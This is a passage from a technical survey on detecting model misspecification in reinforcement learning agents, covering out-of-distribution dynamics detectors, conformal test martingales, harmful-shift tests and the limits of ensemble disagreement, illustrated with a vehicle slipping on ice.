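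Squaring also discards the sign of the error. Over 100 readings, a constant bias of half a standard deviation raises the chi-squared sum by only 1.8 of its standard deviations but shifts the average error by five of its own. Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, therefore test the average. They train one network to predict the next state and another to predict the size of the first one's errors, divide each error by its predicted size, and apply a t-test.

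One experiment applied the test to emergency braking in CARLA, a driving simulator. Increasing the car's acceleration by 10 per cent made the trained agent sometimes hit the obstacle, and the test detected the change with an AUC of 0.82. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a change scores higher than one without, so guessing gives 0.5. For heavy rain at sunset, which made the car overestimate distances, the AUC was 0.93. The results took about 50 steps, or five seconds of braking, to become significant. The network that predicts error sizes is also unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. If it predicts errors that are too large there, the test misses the failure.

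### Comparing with a rival model

Noise cancels completely if the monitor subtracts the surprise of a rival model R instead. The average difference is

KL(Q, P) − KL(Q, R),

with no entropy term, because both models face the same noise. For the 1,000-way draw this can't be positive, since no rival predicts better than the truth. For the failing component, a rival that gives failures a probability of 0.1 gains 0.60 nats per step. At α = 0.01, the first failure is enough for an alarm about nine times in ten, and it comes after ten steps on average. This is the likelihood-ratio bet again, so the same false-alarm guarantee applies.

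The repair works only if the rival is closer to the truth than the model. A flexible network trained on the same summer roads might predict a slip chance of 0.08. On ice, it would do worse than the model, which predicts 0.20, and lose 0.28 nats per step relative to it, so the evidence against the model would shrink. A rival that keeps learning during deployment, like the predictor in universal inference, avoids this problem but takes longer to detect a failure. It still has to predict each outcome before seeing it, or it would appear to gain 6.9 nats on every draw from the correctly modelled machine.

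### Detectors built for reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually call a changed environment "out of distribution". They train detectors on clean runs to recognize normal operation, and the detectors raise an alarm when a score crosses a threshold also set on clean runs.

In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) train five recurrent networks to predict the distribution of each sensor reading from the readings before it. They draw eight samples from each network and score each step by the average distance between the samples and the real reading. This score rises with noise even when the predicted distributions are correct. For correctly predicted normal distributions, the score averages 1.13 standard deviations, so it doubles when the noise doubles.

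Danesh and Fern's benchmark has seven simulated control tasks, with four kinds of sensor fault and four changes to the dynamics, such as wind or stronger gravity. For changed dynamics, their detector had an AUC of 0.78 to 0.87 and an average delay of about 3 to 7 steps. It did better overall than random forests and recurrent networks that predict a single value. But it raised false alarms on 7 to 16 per cent of normal steps, and Danesh and Fern say the rate would have to be orders of magnitude lower for practical use. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead helped with slow sensor drift but made sudden sensor shutdowns harder to detect.

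*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023) introduced PEDM, an ensemble of networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. In the version Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) implemented for *OOD-RL-Bench*, each network samples several possible next states, and the score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the nearest sample. When the state has few dimensions, this score tolerates noise, because a broad prediction usually produces a sample near the outcome. For the same reason, the score can also miss a real error when the prediction is broad. In tests on a simulated lunar lander, PEDM had the highest average AUC of eight detectors, 0.87, but its AUC was only 0.64 when the dynamics changed for one of the lander's four actions.

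World models, which learn a compact internal state from images, allow a different score. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, measure how much the current image x changes the model's prediction of its internal state z. Let h be the model's summary of the past and h₀ a blank summary. The monitor raises an alarm when

KL[p(z | h, x), p(z | h)] > KL[p(z | h, x), p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x), p(z | h₀, x)].

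The left side is large when the past was a poor predictor of the present. The right side replaces a hand-tuned threshold and is large when the past and the image each carry useful information. The tests used a small grid world in which, for example, the door stopped opening or the key could no longer be picked up. The baselines were Danesh and Fern's detector and a threshold on the model's image reconstruction error. The 2025 conference version of *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* adds Atari games and simulated robots, and reports better detection than existing methods.

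Noise could still cause false alarms. Suppose the next image is equally likely to be any of 1,000, and the model assigns each the correct probability whether or not it is given the past. The left side is then 6.9 nats. If the image alone determines z, the right side is also 6.9 nats, so any small inaccuracy in the networks could trigger an alarm. Early in training, before the world model had learned to predict the grid, the method flagged everything as new.

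The detector in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) is meant to flag any next state that differs from the one expected, even where the outcome is inherently random. That makes sense for an agent that should avoid unpredictable places, but the detector would reject even a perfect model of the 1,000-way draw. It uses a conformal method to compare the reconstruction errors of five networks with errors from clean runs. On four tasks with altered physics or disturbed actions, its AUC was 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM.

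The guarantee in the title concerns the detection rate, and meeting it produces many false alarms. With one network and a promised detection rate of 95 per cent, the published rule sets the threshold so low that 95 per cent of clean transitions also exceed it. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge the high false-alarm rate and use several networks to reduce it. The guarantee also requires errors in the changed environment to be at least as large as clean ones, which calibration on clean runs cannot establish.

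### Tests in noisy environments

Chobanov (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed that research had so far focused on noise-free environments with deterministic transitions. In such tests, a monitor that mistakes noise for model failure does not score worse for it. It can even score higher, because one of Danesh and Fern's sensor faults is added random noise.

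Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, ran a harder test. They trained agents and detectors in noisy environments, then made the noise correlated over time at a random moment without changing its strength. PEDM did little better than guessing, with an average AUC of 0.59 when the noise affected observations and 0.57 when it affected the dynamics. In the simplest test, where the observation was pure noise, its AUC was 0.51 and it never raised an alarm within the 200 steps.

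Typicality tests miss correlation between readings. Each reading has the same distribution as before, so the average surprise under a model of uncorrelated noise doesn't change. The data still contain plenty of evidence against that model. If consecutive readings have a correlation of 0.95, the evidence builds up at ½ ln(1/(1 − 0.95²)), or 1.16 nats per step. A rival model that conditioned on the previous reading could reach 4.6 nats in about four steps.

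Nasvytis and colleagues propose DEXTER, a detector that computes hundreds of statistics for each sensor over windows of ten steps, including correlations over time, and uses random decision trees to score how unusual they are. A second version, DEXTER+C, adds up the excess over the normal score and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, set to give false alarms in 1 per cent of clean episodes. In the simplest test, DEXTER had an AUC of 0.89, and DEXTER+C took 20 steps on average to raise an alarm. Likelihood-ratio detectors designed for a shift in the mean had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.79. On a simulated robot arm, these detectors mostly raised the alarm in the first few steps, whether or not anything had changed.

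PEDM was better at detecting large, sudden changes. When a strong extra force was applied in a balancing task, PEDM detected it in about one step, while DEXTER+C never detected it. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two.

In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) replaced DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with two: the average over the window and the similarity of the latest reading to the others. The simpler detector did as well as DEXTER or better in most of the correlated-noise tests, and trained in about 2 seconds instead of 20 minutes. They ask why it works without measuring correlation, and whether it mainly detects the arrival of noise. It probably works because both statistics depend indirectly on correlation. For example, with a correlation of 0.95, the average of ten readings varies almost three times as much as it does when the readings are uncorrelated.

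In the largest comparison, from November 2026, Mittag and colleagues tested 15 detectors on six simulated tasks. They added small random disturbances to the physics of three walking and running tasks, in both clean and faulty runs. Their own detector, ACTI, takes the log-probability of each transition under a forward model and subtracts its log-probability under a model that predicts backwards in time. They hoped that difficulty common to both directions would cancel. ACTI then subtracts the clean-run average for the same point in the episode, divides by the clean-run standard deviation, takes the absolute value and averages over 20 steps.

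| Detector | AUC | Average delay (steps) | False alarms when catching 95% of faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.96 | 11 | 13% |
| PEDM | 0.92 | 13 | 22% |
| Error of a single network | 0.91 | 12 | 24% |
| DEXTER | 0.91 | 46 | 21% |
| DEXTER+C | 0.90 | 132 | 29% |

The backward model was unnecessary. Without it, the AUC was not significantly different and alarms came about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the forward-only version. Subtracting the clean average for each point in the episode, rather than one average for the whole episode, cut the delay by 16 steps. In effect, this subtracts expected surprise, with the expectation measured instead of computed from the model. It can go wrong if the agent reaches a noisy place earlier than usual, because the average is tied to the time step rather than the agent's location.

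The delays in the table come from thresholds that about 5 per cent of normal steps cross (4 per cent for DEXTER+C). At 5 per cent, that is roughly 25 false alarms in a 500-step episode. For a betting monitor, an α of 0.05 would allow a false alarm in only one of every 20 deployments. Three of the four faults in the main comparison altered only the recorded observations. When the lunar lander's dynamics changed, both ACTI and PEDM had an AUC of about 0.8.

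Earlier figures may be too high, because prediction errors often grow during an episode even when nothing is wrong. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of clean runs as faulty, eight of the 15 detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, appeared to detect a fault. The researchers avoid this problem by comparing each faulty step with the same step of a clean run. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the same correction reduced one detector's AUC from 0.90 to 0.54.

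### One model's errors and a whole set

A threshold tuned on clean runs tests whether the errors look as they did in training, not whether every model in the uncertainty set fails. Suppose the vehicle's designers collect their data on a road with a slip chance of 0.125 and set the alarm at 22 slips in 100 steps, which that road reaches less than 1 per cent of the time. A road with a slip chance of 0.20 reaches it 35 per cent of the time. These are false alarms, because the set includes that road and the pessimistic policy already plans for it. Keeping false alarms below 1 per cent for every model in the set requires raising the threshold to 31 slips.

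A single threshold on the smallest surprise across the models does not solve the problem, because expected surprise differs between models. For example, two models with slip chances of 0.05 and 0.20 have expected surprises of 0.20 and 0.50 nats per step. The threshold has to be above 0.50, or the monitor would reject the second model when it is true. If the real slip chance is 0.10, the average surprise is 0.35 under the first model and 0.36 under the second, so the monitor raises no alarm although neither model fits. Comparing the average surprise under each model with that model's expected surprise would eventually reject both, since the average is too high for the first and too low for the second.

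PEDM's score resembles a test of a whole set of models, because it is high only when no sample from any network is near the outcome. But its networks all learn from the same clean data, and its threshold comes from the same environment. The score can also stay low if a different network predicts each step well, which can delay detection, as in universal inference.

Thresholds from clean runs also depend on the policy that produced those runs. Mittag and colleagues fitted separate detectors to each of ten trained policies per task. A pessimistic agent that becomes more cautious will visit different states, some of them harder to predict. Its prediction errors can then cross the old threshold even if one of its models is exactly right.

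## What do conformal martingales guarantee for an agent that acts?

Thresholds set on clean runs do not limit the false alarms that build up over a long deployment. Conformal test martingales also compare new scores with clean ones, but they bet on the comparison, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. This limit holds for any distribution of scores, provided that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of the sequence is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution, for example, are exchangeable.

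### Betting on ranks

Suppose the vehicle scores each step of braking by the error in its predicted speed, and nine steps on a dry road gave errors below 0.5 m/s. The conformal p-value of a tenth error is the number of larger errors, plus a random fraction of the number of errors equal to it (including itself), divided by ten. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the errors are exchangeable and each one is added to the comparison sample after its own test, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

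Each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + ε(p − ½), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. This factor averages 1 when p is uniform, so the bet is fair. With ε = −1 the factor is 1.5 − p, which is highest for small p-values and hence for unusually large errors. The gambler's wealth is the conformal test martingale. By Ville's inequality, raising an alarm when it reaches 1/α keeps the false-alarm probability at most α.

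Now let the vehicle brake five times on ice, with the random fraction fixed at one half to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Error (m/s) | p-value | Payoff | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 1.36 | 1.98 |
| 1.4 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 2.88 |
| 1.0 | 0.19 | 1.31 | 3.77 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 1.32 | 4.98 |

All five errors are larger than any from the dry road, but the last two have p-values near 0.2 because the monitor also compares them with the earlier errors on ice. This effect, called contamination, occurs when observations made after a shift enter the comparison sample and make later ones look normal.

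If every error on ice exceeds every dry one, a typical run reaches a wealth of 100 after about 23 steps. It would take about 12 if the comparison sample still contained only dry errors. When the sample starts with only four dry errors, the typical wealth peaks at about 30 and then falls, so the monitor may never raise an alarm. Contamination therefore harms detection most when the shift comes early.

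### Keeping the comparison sample clean

The obvious repair, comparing every new error with only the original nine, means the p-values are no longer independent. The nine errors may have been low by luck, in which case all later errors tend to look high. If each new error had an independent one-in-ten chance of exceeding all nine, the probability of five in a row doing so would be 1 in 100,000. The actual probability, when nothing has changed, is 1 in 2,002. A betting strategy that assumes independence could therefore accumulate a lot of wealth even though the road had not changed.

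Shaer and colleagues proposed a correction in 2026 that charges the gambler for this uncertainty. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, write the payoff as

1 + κ[η(p − ½) − |η|ε(p)],

where p is now the share of reference scores no larger than the new one, η is the size and direction of the bet, and κ is a constant that keeps the payoff from going negative. The margin ε(p) bounds the error in estimating the clean distribution from the reference sample. A simple choice is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) for n reference scores, which holds with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.039 for 1,000 scores and 0.41 for nine. Since p can never be more than 0.5 from one half, nine scores leave the gambler almost nothing to win.

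The guarantee also allows a false-alarm probability above α. If the reference sample is unlucky, the margin fails, so the overall false-alarm probability is only known to be at most α + (1 − α)δ. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 14.5 per cent, although Liu and colleagues observed false alarms in at most 1 per cent of simulated runs for each reference sample size.

Those runs used continuous scores, and the correction can fail badly without them. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) applied it to tosses of a fair coin that never changed, and it raised a false alarm in all 5,000 repetitions. One side of the coin gave a p of about 0.5 and the other a p of 1, so the average was 0.75 instead of 0.5. Each entry in the vehicle's record of slips also has only two possible outcomes, so the correction would raise false alarms there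 too.

Kuang and Xia's own method, from September 2026, needs no margin because it uses the exact probabilities. The n reference scores divide the line into n + 1 gaps. If nothing has changed, the probability that the next score lands in gap j, given where the previous t − 1 landed, is

(1 + number already in gap j) / (n + t).

A gap that already contains many scores is probably wide, so later scores are likely to fall in it too. For the vehicle, the chances that successive errors land above all nine dry ones are 1/10, 2/11, 3/12, 4/13 and 5/14, which multiply to the 1 in 2,002 above. Bets at odds set by these probabilities are fair, and the false-alarm guarantee holds at α itself, with ties broken at random.

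They tested it on images from a standard set, scoring each image by how uncertain a pretrained classifier was about it. With 20 clean reference images, their method detected severe corruption within 28 images in 80 per cent of trials, while Shaer and colleagues' method did not reach that rate within 5,000 images. With 50 reference images, their method reached it within 20 images and Shaer and colleagues' within 94.

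Kuang and Xia also prove that a small reference sample limits how often a method can detect a shift if it makes no assumption about the clean distribution. An endless stream of new scores can reveal the new distribution perfectly, but the clean distribution must still be estimated from the reference sample. For example, if a normally distributed score shifts by half a standard deviation and there are 20 reference scores, no such test with α = 0.05 can detect the shift in more than 72 per cent of runs, however many new scores it uses.

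### The cost of not knowing when the shift comes

When a shift comes late, the gambler first has to win back what the bets lost beforehand. Liu and colleagues' repair, from October 2026, is to start a new strategy at every step s with a share of the original money, like the vehicle's restarted bets. Each strategy divides its money among cash, a bet that scores have risen and a bet that they have fallen, and it moves towards whichever division would have earned most since it started. The shares are

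ln 2 × [1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2)],

which add up to 1 but shrink almost as slowly as that allows.

Liu and colleagues' shares would also shorten the delay for a monitor that bets directly against the vehicle's models. Shares of 6/(π²s²) delayed the alarm by up to 93 steps if the ice began at step 101, and by up to 181 if it began at step 10,001. With Liu and colleagues' shares, these maximum delays fall to 77 and 134 steps.

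No method can avoid some growth of this kind. Liu and colleagues prove that if a monitor's probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, then for every large t there is a shift time between t and 2t at which its expected delay is at least

(1 − α)² / (4 · KL(Q, P)) × ln(t/α),

less a term of order ln ln t. Here P and Q are the distributions before and after the shift, and the result holds even for a monitor that knows both.

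The detection delay grows with the logarithm of the shift time because the probability of ever raising a false alarm must stay at or below α. Suppose the monitor usually raises an alarm within d steps of a shift, and divide the steps from t to 2t into windows of length d. The false-alarm probabilities of the windows add up to at most α, so at least one window has a probability of no more than about αd/t. If the shift comes at the start of that window, the monitor usually has to raise an alarm where it would almost never raise one under P, and that takes about ln(t/(αd)) nats of evidence. Monitors that limit only the average rate of false alarms avoid this growth in delay, because they are allowed to keep raising false alarms.

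Liu and colleagues' method detected shifts much faster than two older conformal methods in a test on images. The test used photographs from ImageNet, followed by heavily corrupted ones from the ImageNet-C benchmark, and scored each by a classifier's uncertainty. After 8,000 clean images, with 1,000 in the reference sample, their method took a median of 51 corrupted images to raise an alarm, compared with 245 for Shaer and colleagues' method. It detected 82 per cent of the shifts within 100 images, and neither of the older methods detected any that fast.

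Kuang and Xia's method helps less with late shifts. When a simulated score rose by two standard deviations after 4,000 clean observations, the method needed 113 more observations to detect the change in 80 per cent of runs, compared with 147 for Shaer and colleagues' method. In the same setting, Liu and colleagues report median delays of 30 for their method and 122 for Shaer and colleagues'. It should be possible to restart Kuang and Xia's bets in the same way, since splitting money among fair bets in fixed proportions is still fair.

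However, long runs require a lot of memory or computing time. Liu and colleagues' fast implementation would fill 32 gibibytes of memory after roughly 20,000 observations, or about half an hour for a vehicle taking ten steps a second. Their direct implementation uses less memory, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of observations.

All these methods also depend on the score. Bets that scores have risen or fallen miss a change that only spreads them out symmetrically. When Kuang and Xia increased the standard deviation by 50% without changing the mean, such bets almost never detected the change within 1,000 observations, while a bet on distance from the middle nearly always did.

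### Shifts that do no harm

A conformal martingale can raise an alarm even when road conditions improve. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) instead presents a test for whether performance has worsened by more than a chosen tolerance. The designers pick a bounded loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the risk is its average. The monitor first computes an upper confidence bound on the original risk from clean data. During deployment, it maintains a lower confidence bound on the current risk, valid at every step simultaneously, and raises an alarm when that lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

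In one experiment they distorted handwritten digits in several ways and allowed a classifier's error rate to rise by up to 10 percentage points. Only the distortion that shifted the digits and applied similar transformations was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to the human eye. In another experiment, only the most intense of three levels of fog consistently hurt a classifier of photographs.

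This test needs the right answers, which for many deployed classifiers arrive late or never. An agent has an advantage because the next state shows whether its prediction was right. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit instead of a comparison with clean data. If the vehicle counts each slip as a loss of 1 and sets the limit at 0.20, the test checks whether the chance of a slip is higher than any of the vehicle's models allow. It does not detect roads that are safer than the models predict.

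For sharp shifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas assume that the risk jumps to a new level and stays there. For gradual shifts, they test the running risk, the average over all steps since monitoring began, using a confidence bound that remains valid while the risk changes. In a simulation, they raised one class's share of the examples from 25 to 85 per cent, in steps every 200 observations, and the test consistently detected the harm.

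The running risk averages over all past steps, though, so it can be slow to reflect a change. If the vehicle drives 1,000 steps with a slip chance of 0.05 before reaching the ice, its running risk does not pass 0.20 until the vehicle has spent 750 steps on the ice. Until then, the test has nothing to detect. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention starting a new test at every step, which avoids the problem but guarantees only a minimum average time between false alarms.

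### Separating new situations from new behaviour

*WATCH* is designed to ignore harmless shifts while keeping the speed of conformal methods. Prinster and colleagues distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in how outputs depend on inputs. In their example of a model that predicts sepsis, the inputs change if the hospital starts to admit younger patients, and the dependence changes if a new microbe makes the disease more severe in children. For an agent, the input would be the current state and action, and the output the next state. An agent's monitor needs to make this distinction because a new policy changes the inputs, but only a change in the environment can alter how the next state depends on them.

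The method runs two martingales. The first tracks only the inputs. When it grows large, the second begins to reweight the comparison sample to resemble the new inputs, using a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. For example, an older patient in the sample counts for more if older patients have become more common. If the reweighted scores still look wrong, the monitor raises an alarm.

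On medical-spending data, a harmless change in the inputs caused the ordinary conformal martingale to raise needless alarms, while the weighted one adapted. When the relationship between inputs and outputs changed, the weighted martingale detected the change after an average of 116 observations, compared with 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test at the same false-alarm probability of 1 per cent.

The false-alarm guarantee does not carry over to an agent, for two reasons. It holds only if the weights are exactly right, and no weights can make a comparison sample resemble states that do not appear in it. An agent that drives somewhere new could trigger the alarm even if its models are accurate there. The guarantee also requires that each observation depend only on the values of the earlier ones, not on their order. A vehicle's positions violate this condition, because its next position depends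 on which earlier one was the most recent. Prinster and colleagues added the condition in a correction, after finding a sequence of three observations for which the original theorem was false.

### The wrong comparison for an uncertainty set

Even with exchangeable data, conformal methods have the same limitation as thresholds tuned on clean runs. They compare new observations with past ones, not with the agent's models. Suppose the vehicle is calibrated and deployed on the same icy road, where its slip chance is always 0.40. Slips follow the same pattern before and after deployment, so the p-values are uniform and the martingale does not tend to grow, even though 100 steps are usually enough to contradict every model in the set.

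Suppose instead that the slip chance rises from 0.05 to 0.20. Both values are in the set, so an alarm would be a false alarm. A gambler who knew both values would gain 0.140 nats per step from this change, more than the 0.105 nats per step that a gambler could gain against the set on ice. A good shift detector could therefore react faster to this change, which the vehicle is prepared for, than a test of the set would react to ice, which the vehicle is not prepared for.

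Observations along a trajectory are also not exchangeable. A drive from a town to a motorway produces low speeds followed by high ones, and most reorderings of that record are physically impossible. A conformal martingale applied to speed would flag the motorway as a shift. Applying it to prediction errors helps, because a good model removes much of the dependence. But even a correct model makes larger errors on gravel, so a long stretch of it could still cause a false alarm.

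An agent that keeps learning adds another difficulty, because Liu and colleagues require every score to come from the same fixed function. If the vehicle retrains its network during the drive, its earlier and later errors come from different versions of the network. On an unchanged road, the errors may shrink as the network improves, and a martingale that bets on smaller errors would report a shift. On ice, the network may adapt quickly enough to shrink the errors before the monitor has enough evidence for an alarm. If the data are exchangeable, retraining on all of them after every observation and rescoring everything could make the scores exchangeable again, but this takes a lot of computation.

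### Using the model's own prediction as the comparison

The bets themselves can be kept if the comparison comes from a model instead of past data. Before step t, let F_t(x) be the probability that the model gives to an outcome no larger than x, given the whole history and the action just chosen. After observing the outcome x_t, the monitor computes

u_t = F_t(x_t).

If the model is true and the outcome is continuous, u_t is uniform between 0 and 1. Hao and Chan's test applies the same conversion to a single fixed distribution, whereas here the distribution may be different at every step.

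This works for a single trajectory under any policy. The policy influences which distribution F_t applies, but for any F_t, u_t is uniform given everything that happened before, so the values are independent of one another. As with likelihood ratios, the agent may learn or change its goals, as long as its choices don't use information the model lacks about the next outcome.

For outcomes such as slips, the monitor assigns each outcome an interval as wide as its probability under the model, then draws a value uniformly from that interval. Under the 0.20 model, a step without a slip gives a value between 0 and 0.8, and a slip gives one between 0.8 and 1. If slips do have probability 0.20, the values are uniform between 0 and 1. On ice, 40 per cent of the values fall between 0.8 and 1, and the average of all values is 0.60.

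The gambler can now use the conformal bet 1 + η(u − ½), which needs no margin and no reference sample that could be contaminated. When η is positive, this single bet tests the vehicle's whole set, as the bet on 0.40 against 0.20 did. It raises an alarm on a road that was icy from the start, while a rise from 0.05 to 0.20 triggers it with probability at most α. With η = 1, wealth grows by about 0.050 nats per step on ice, so the alarm takes about 92 steps at α = 0.01. A bet that pays 2 when u is above 0.8 and 0.75 otherwise takes about 44 steps, because it is the original likelihood-ratio bet in another form.

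Many learned models can produce samples but not probabilities. With such a model, the monitor can simulate 19 possible next states from the actual state and action, then rank the real next state among them. If the model is true, the real outcome and the 19 simulated ones are independent draws from the same distribution, so they are exchangeable even though the trajectory is not. The rank is then equally likely to be any of 20 values at each step, whatever came before. The ranking score can come from a network that keeps learning, as long as the monitor fixes the score function before each step and applies it equally to all 20 outcomes.

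A rank carries less information than a probability, so with 19 samples the monitor cannot distinguish an outcome that is rare under the model from one that is impossible. A single bet can multiply the stake by at most 20. Rejecting a whole ensemble again requires a separate game against each network, so five networks need 95 simulated transitions per step. If the networks continue to learn, the games test their successive forecasts rather than a fixed set of models.

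## Why does agreement among models not show that they are right?

Models that share an error can agree closely and all be wrong. Designers still often take low ensemble disagreement, meaning a small spread among the predictions, as a sign that the models are reliable. Comparing an ensemble's predictions with one another takes less work than testing each network against outcomes, and a monitor can do it before the agent acts.

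### What the spread measures

Suppose the vehicle has five models, which give slip chances of 0.18, 0.185, 0.19, 0.195 and 0.20. Let m_i be the prediction of model i, m̄ the mean of the M predictions, and q the true slip chance. Then

(1/M) Σ(m_i − q)² = (m̄ − q)² + (1/M) Σ(m_i − m̄)².

The left side is the models' average squared error. On the right, (m̄ − q)² is the error they share, and the remaining term is their disagreement. The disagreement term does not contain the true slip chance q, so a monitor can compute it without any outcomes, but it cannot measure how far the mean is from q.

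On ice, the models' mean prediction is wrong by 0.21, which is 30 times the predictions' standard deviation of 0.007. The average squared error is 0.04415, of which 0.0441 is error the models share and 0.00005 comes from their disagreement. On a road with a slip chance of 0.19, the models would disagree just as much, but their mean prediction would be exactly right.

Wide disagreement does not show misspecification either, because it measures the width of the uncertainty set, not whether the set contains the truth. For example, five models with slip chances spaced evenly from 0.05 to 0.20 have a standard deviation of 0.053, but if the true slip chance is 0.125, the middle one is exactly right.

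*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) uses a more general decomposition, which also covers surprise. It splits expected loss into noise, bias and variance, where variance includes everything that would change if the designers collected new data and retrained. The members of an ordinary ensemble train on the same data with different random seeds, so their spread omits the variation due to the data. When Jiménez and colleagues trained ten networks on each of 20 simulated datasets, the predictions varied more than an ordinary ten-network ensemble indicated. Disagreement among models can therefore underestimate even the variance.

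### How models come to share an error

The simplest reason models can agree and still be wrong is that they share training data. If all five of the vehicle's networks learned from the same summer roads, their training data contains no ice. Missing variables have a similar effect. If no network receives the road temperature or anything else that distinguishes ice from dry road, each network's prediction is the same for both surfaces.

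Models can also agree on a wrong prediction because they share an output form that can't represent the correct one. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, describe a car approaching a point where its lane splits in two. The correct prediction has two peaks, one for each branch. A model that can only output a normal distribution puts its mean between them, which sends the car between the lanes. Training more such models gives roughly the same answer each time, so the ensemble agrees on the wrong path.

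Flexible networks can share errors too, because training usually includes regularisation, which favours simpler functions. In one of Jiménez and colleagues' experiments, the networks failed to learn the true function's rapid oscillation in a region with almost no noise, yet they agreed with one another there. Training had treated part of their error as randomness, so they overestimated the noise, which would also make a surprise monitor less sensitive.

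Models from different developers can still make the same errors. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, used six language models from four families to simulate survey respondents in 12 countries, and compared their answers to 60 questions with real survey results. Of the variance in the models' errors, 58 per cent was common to all six. About two thirds of this shared part was the same in every country, so Zerhoudi estimated it from seven countries and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. This reduced the average error in the predicted share of respondents choosing an answer from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The models disagreed as much as before, because the same amount was subtracted from each model's prediction.

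### Disagreement as a form of pessimism

Disagreement became a common basis for pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions for itself. If it plans with a learned model, it may choose actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them. *MOPO* (2020) addresses this by penalising rewards where the model is uncertain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form as

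r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u is the model's uncertainty about action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. MOPO's guarantee requires u to be large enough to cover the model's true error. Its original implementation used the largest variance that any member predicted, but later methods in the same style typically use disagreement.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, instead divide state–action pairs into known and unknown. In their theory, a pair is known only if the total variation distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one is guaranteed to be at most some limit d. Unknown pairs lead to an absorbing state with a large penalty. If the model has the right starting distribution, the return it predicts for a policy exceeds the true return by at most

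2γRd / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less each later reward counts.

The practical version of MOReL replaces the guarantee with a threshold on the largest disagreement between any two members. The vehicle's five models differ by at most 0.02. If that were also the limit on their true error, the model could overestimate the return by at most 3.6R with γ = 0.9. On ice, their mean is wrong by 0.21, for which the same formula gives 37.8R. Returns can only range from −10R to 10R, so a bound of 37.8R rules nothing out. The agent would still treat the icy road as known because its models agree.

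MOReL nevertheless worked well on standard benchmarks, with the best results on 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, compared with 5 for the best earlier method. Those benchmarks run the agent in the same environment that produced its data, so the main danger is straying into situations that the data do not cover, where separately trained networks often disagree. The benchmarks do not test what happens when the environment itself changes, such as when a familiar-looking road becomes icy.

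### Right order, wrong size

Disagreement among models can rank errors correctly without showing how large they are. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested how well it indicates both the order and the size of errors in RWM-U, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. RWM-U penalises rewards according to how much its five predictors disagree. Singh compared its forecasts with ten recorded runs of 20 seconds each. For forecasts up to 100 steps ahead, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Disagreement ranked the errors better than the number of steps ahead did.

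Only 4.6 per cent of errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with the roughly 68 per cent expected if the errors were normally distributed and the models' disagreement matched their size. Even for forecasts one step ahead, the figure was only 16 per cent, so the problem began before errors had time to build up.

This was partly because the released code averaged the five predictions at each step and fed the average back to every member, so differences between the members could not accumulate, although their errors did. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33 per cent.

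The members also shared too much of one network, with 89 per cent of each member's parameters identical to those of the others. Singh trained new ensembles to measure the effect. When each member continued from its own predictions, coverage was 46 per cent for members that shared a network and 60 per cent for fully separate ones. These figures come from only four test trajectories, but separate networks also did better in a larger comparison.

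Changing λ can correct a penalty for a constant error in scale, but the released model's disagreement had to be multiplied by different factors, 6.6 at one step and 31 at 100 steps. Singh did not train a policy, so it is unknown how these errors affect the robot's behaviour.

Disagreement among models can also fall while their error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied world models of the kind used by Dreamer, an agent that learns by imagining sequences of compressed internal states. They started 50-step imagined sequences in unfamiliar states. Disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, while the error in the robot's predicted body position kept growing. The imagined sequences had drifted towards familiar internal states, where the ensemble members agreed. The models also overestimated the rewards in these sequences. When real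 observations corrected the internal state at every step, the reward predictions were accurate, so the failure mainly affects long plans made without new observations.

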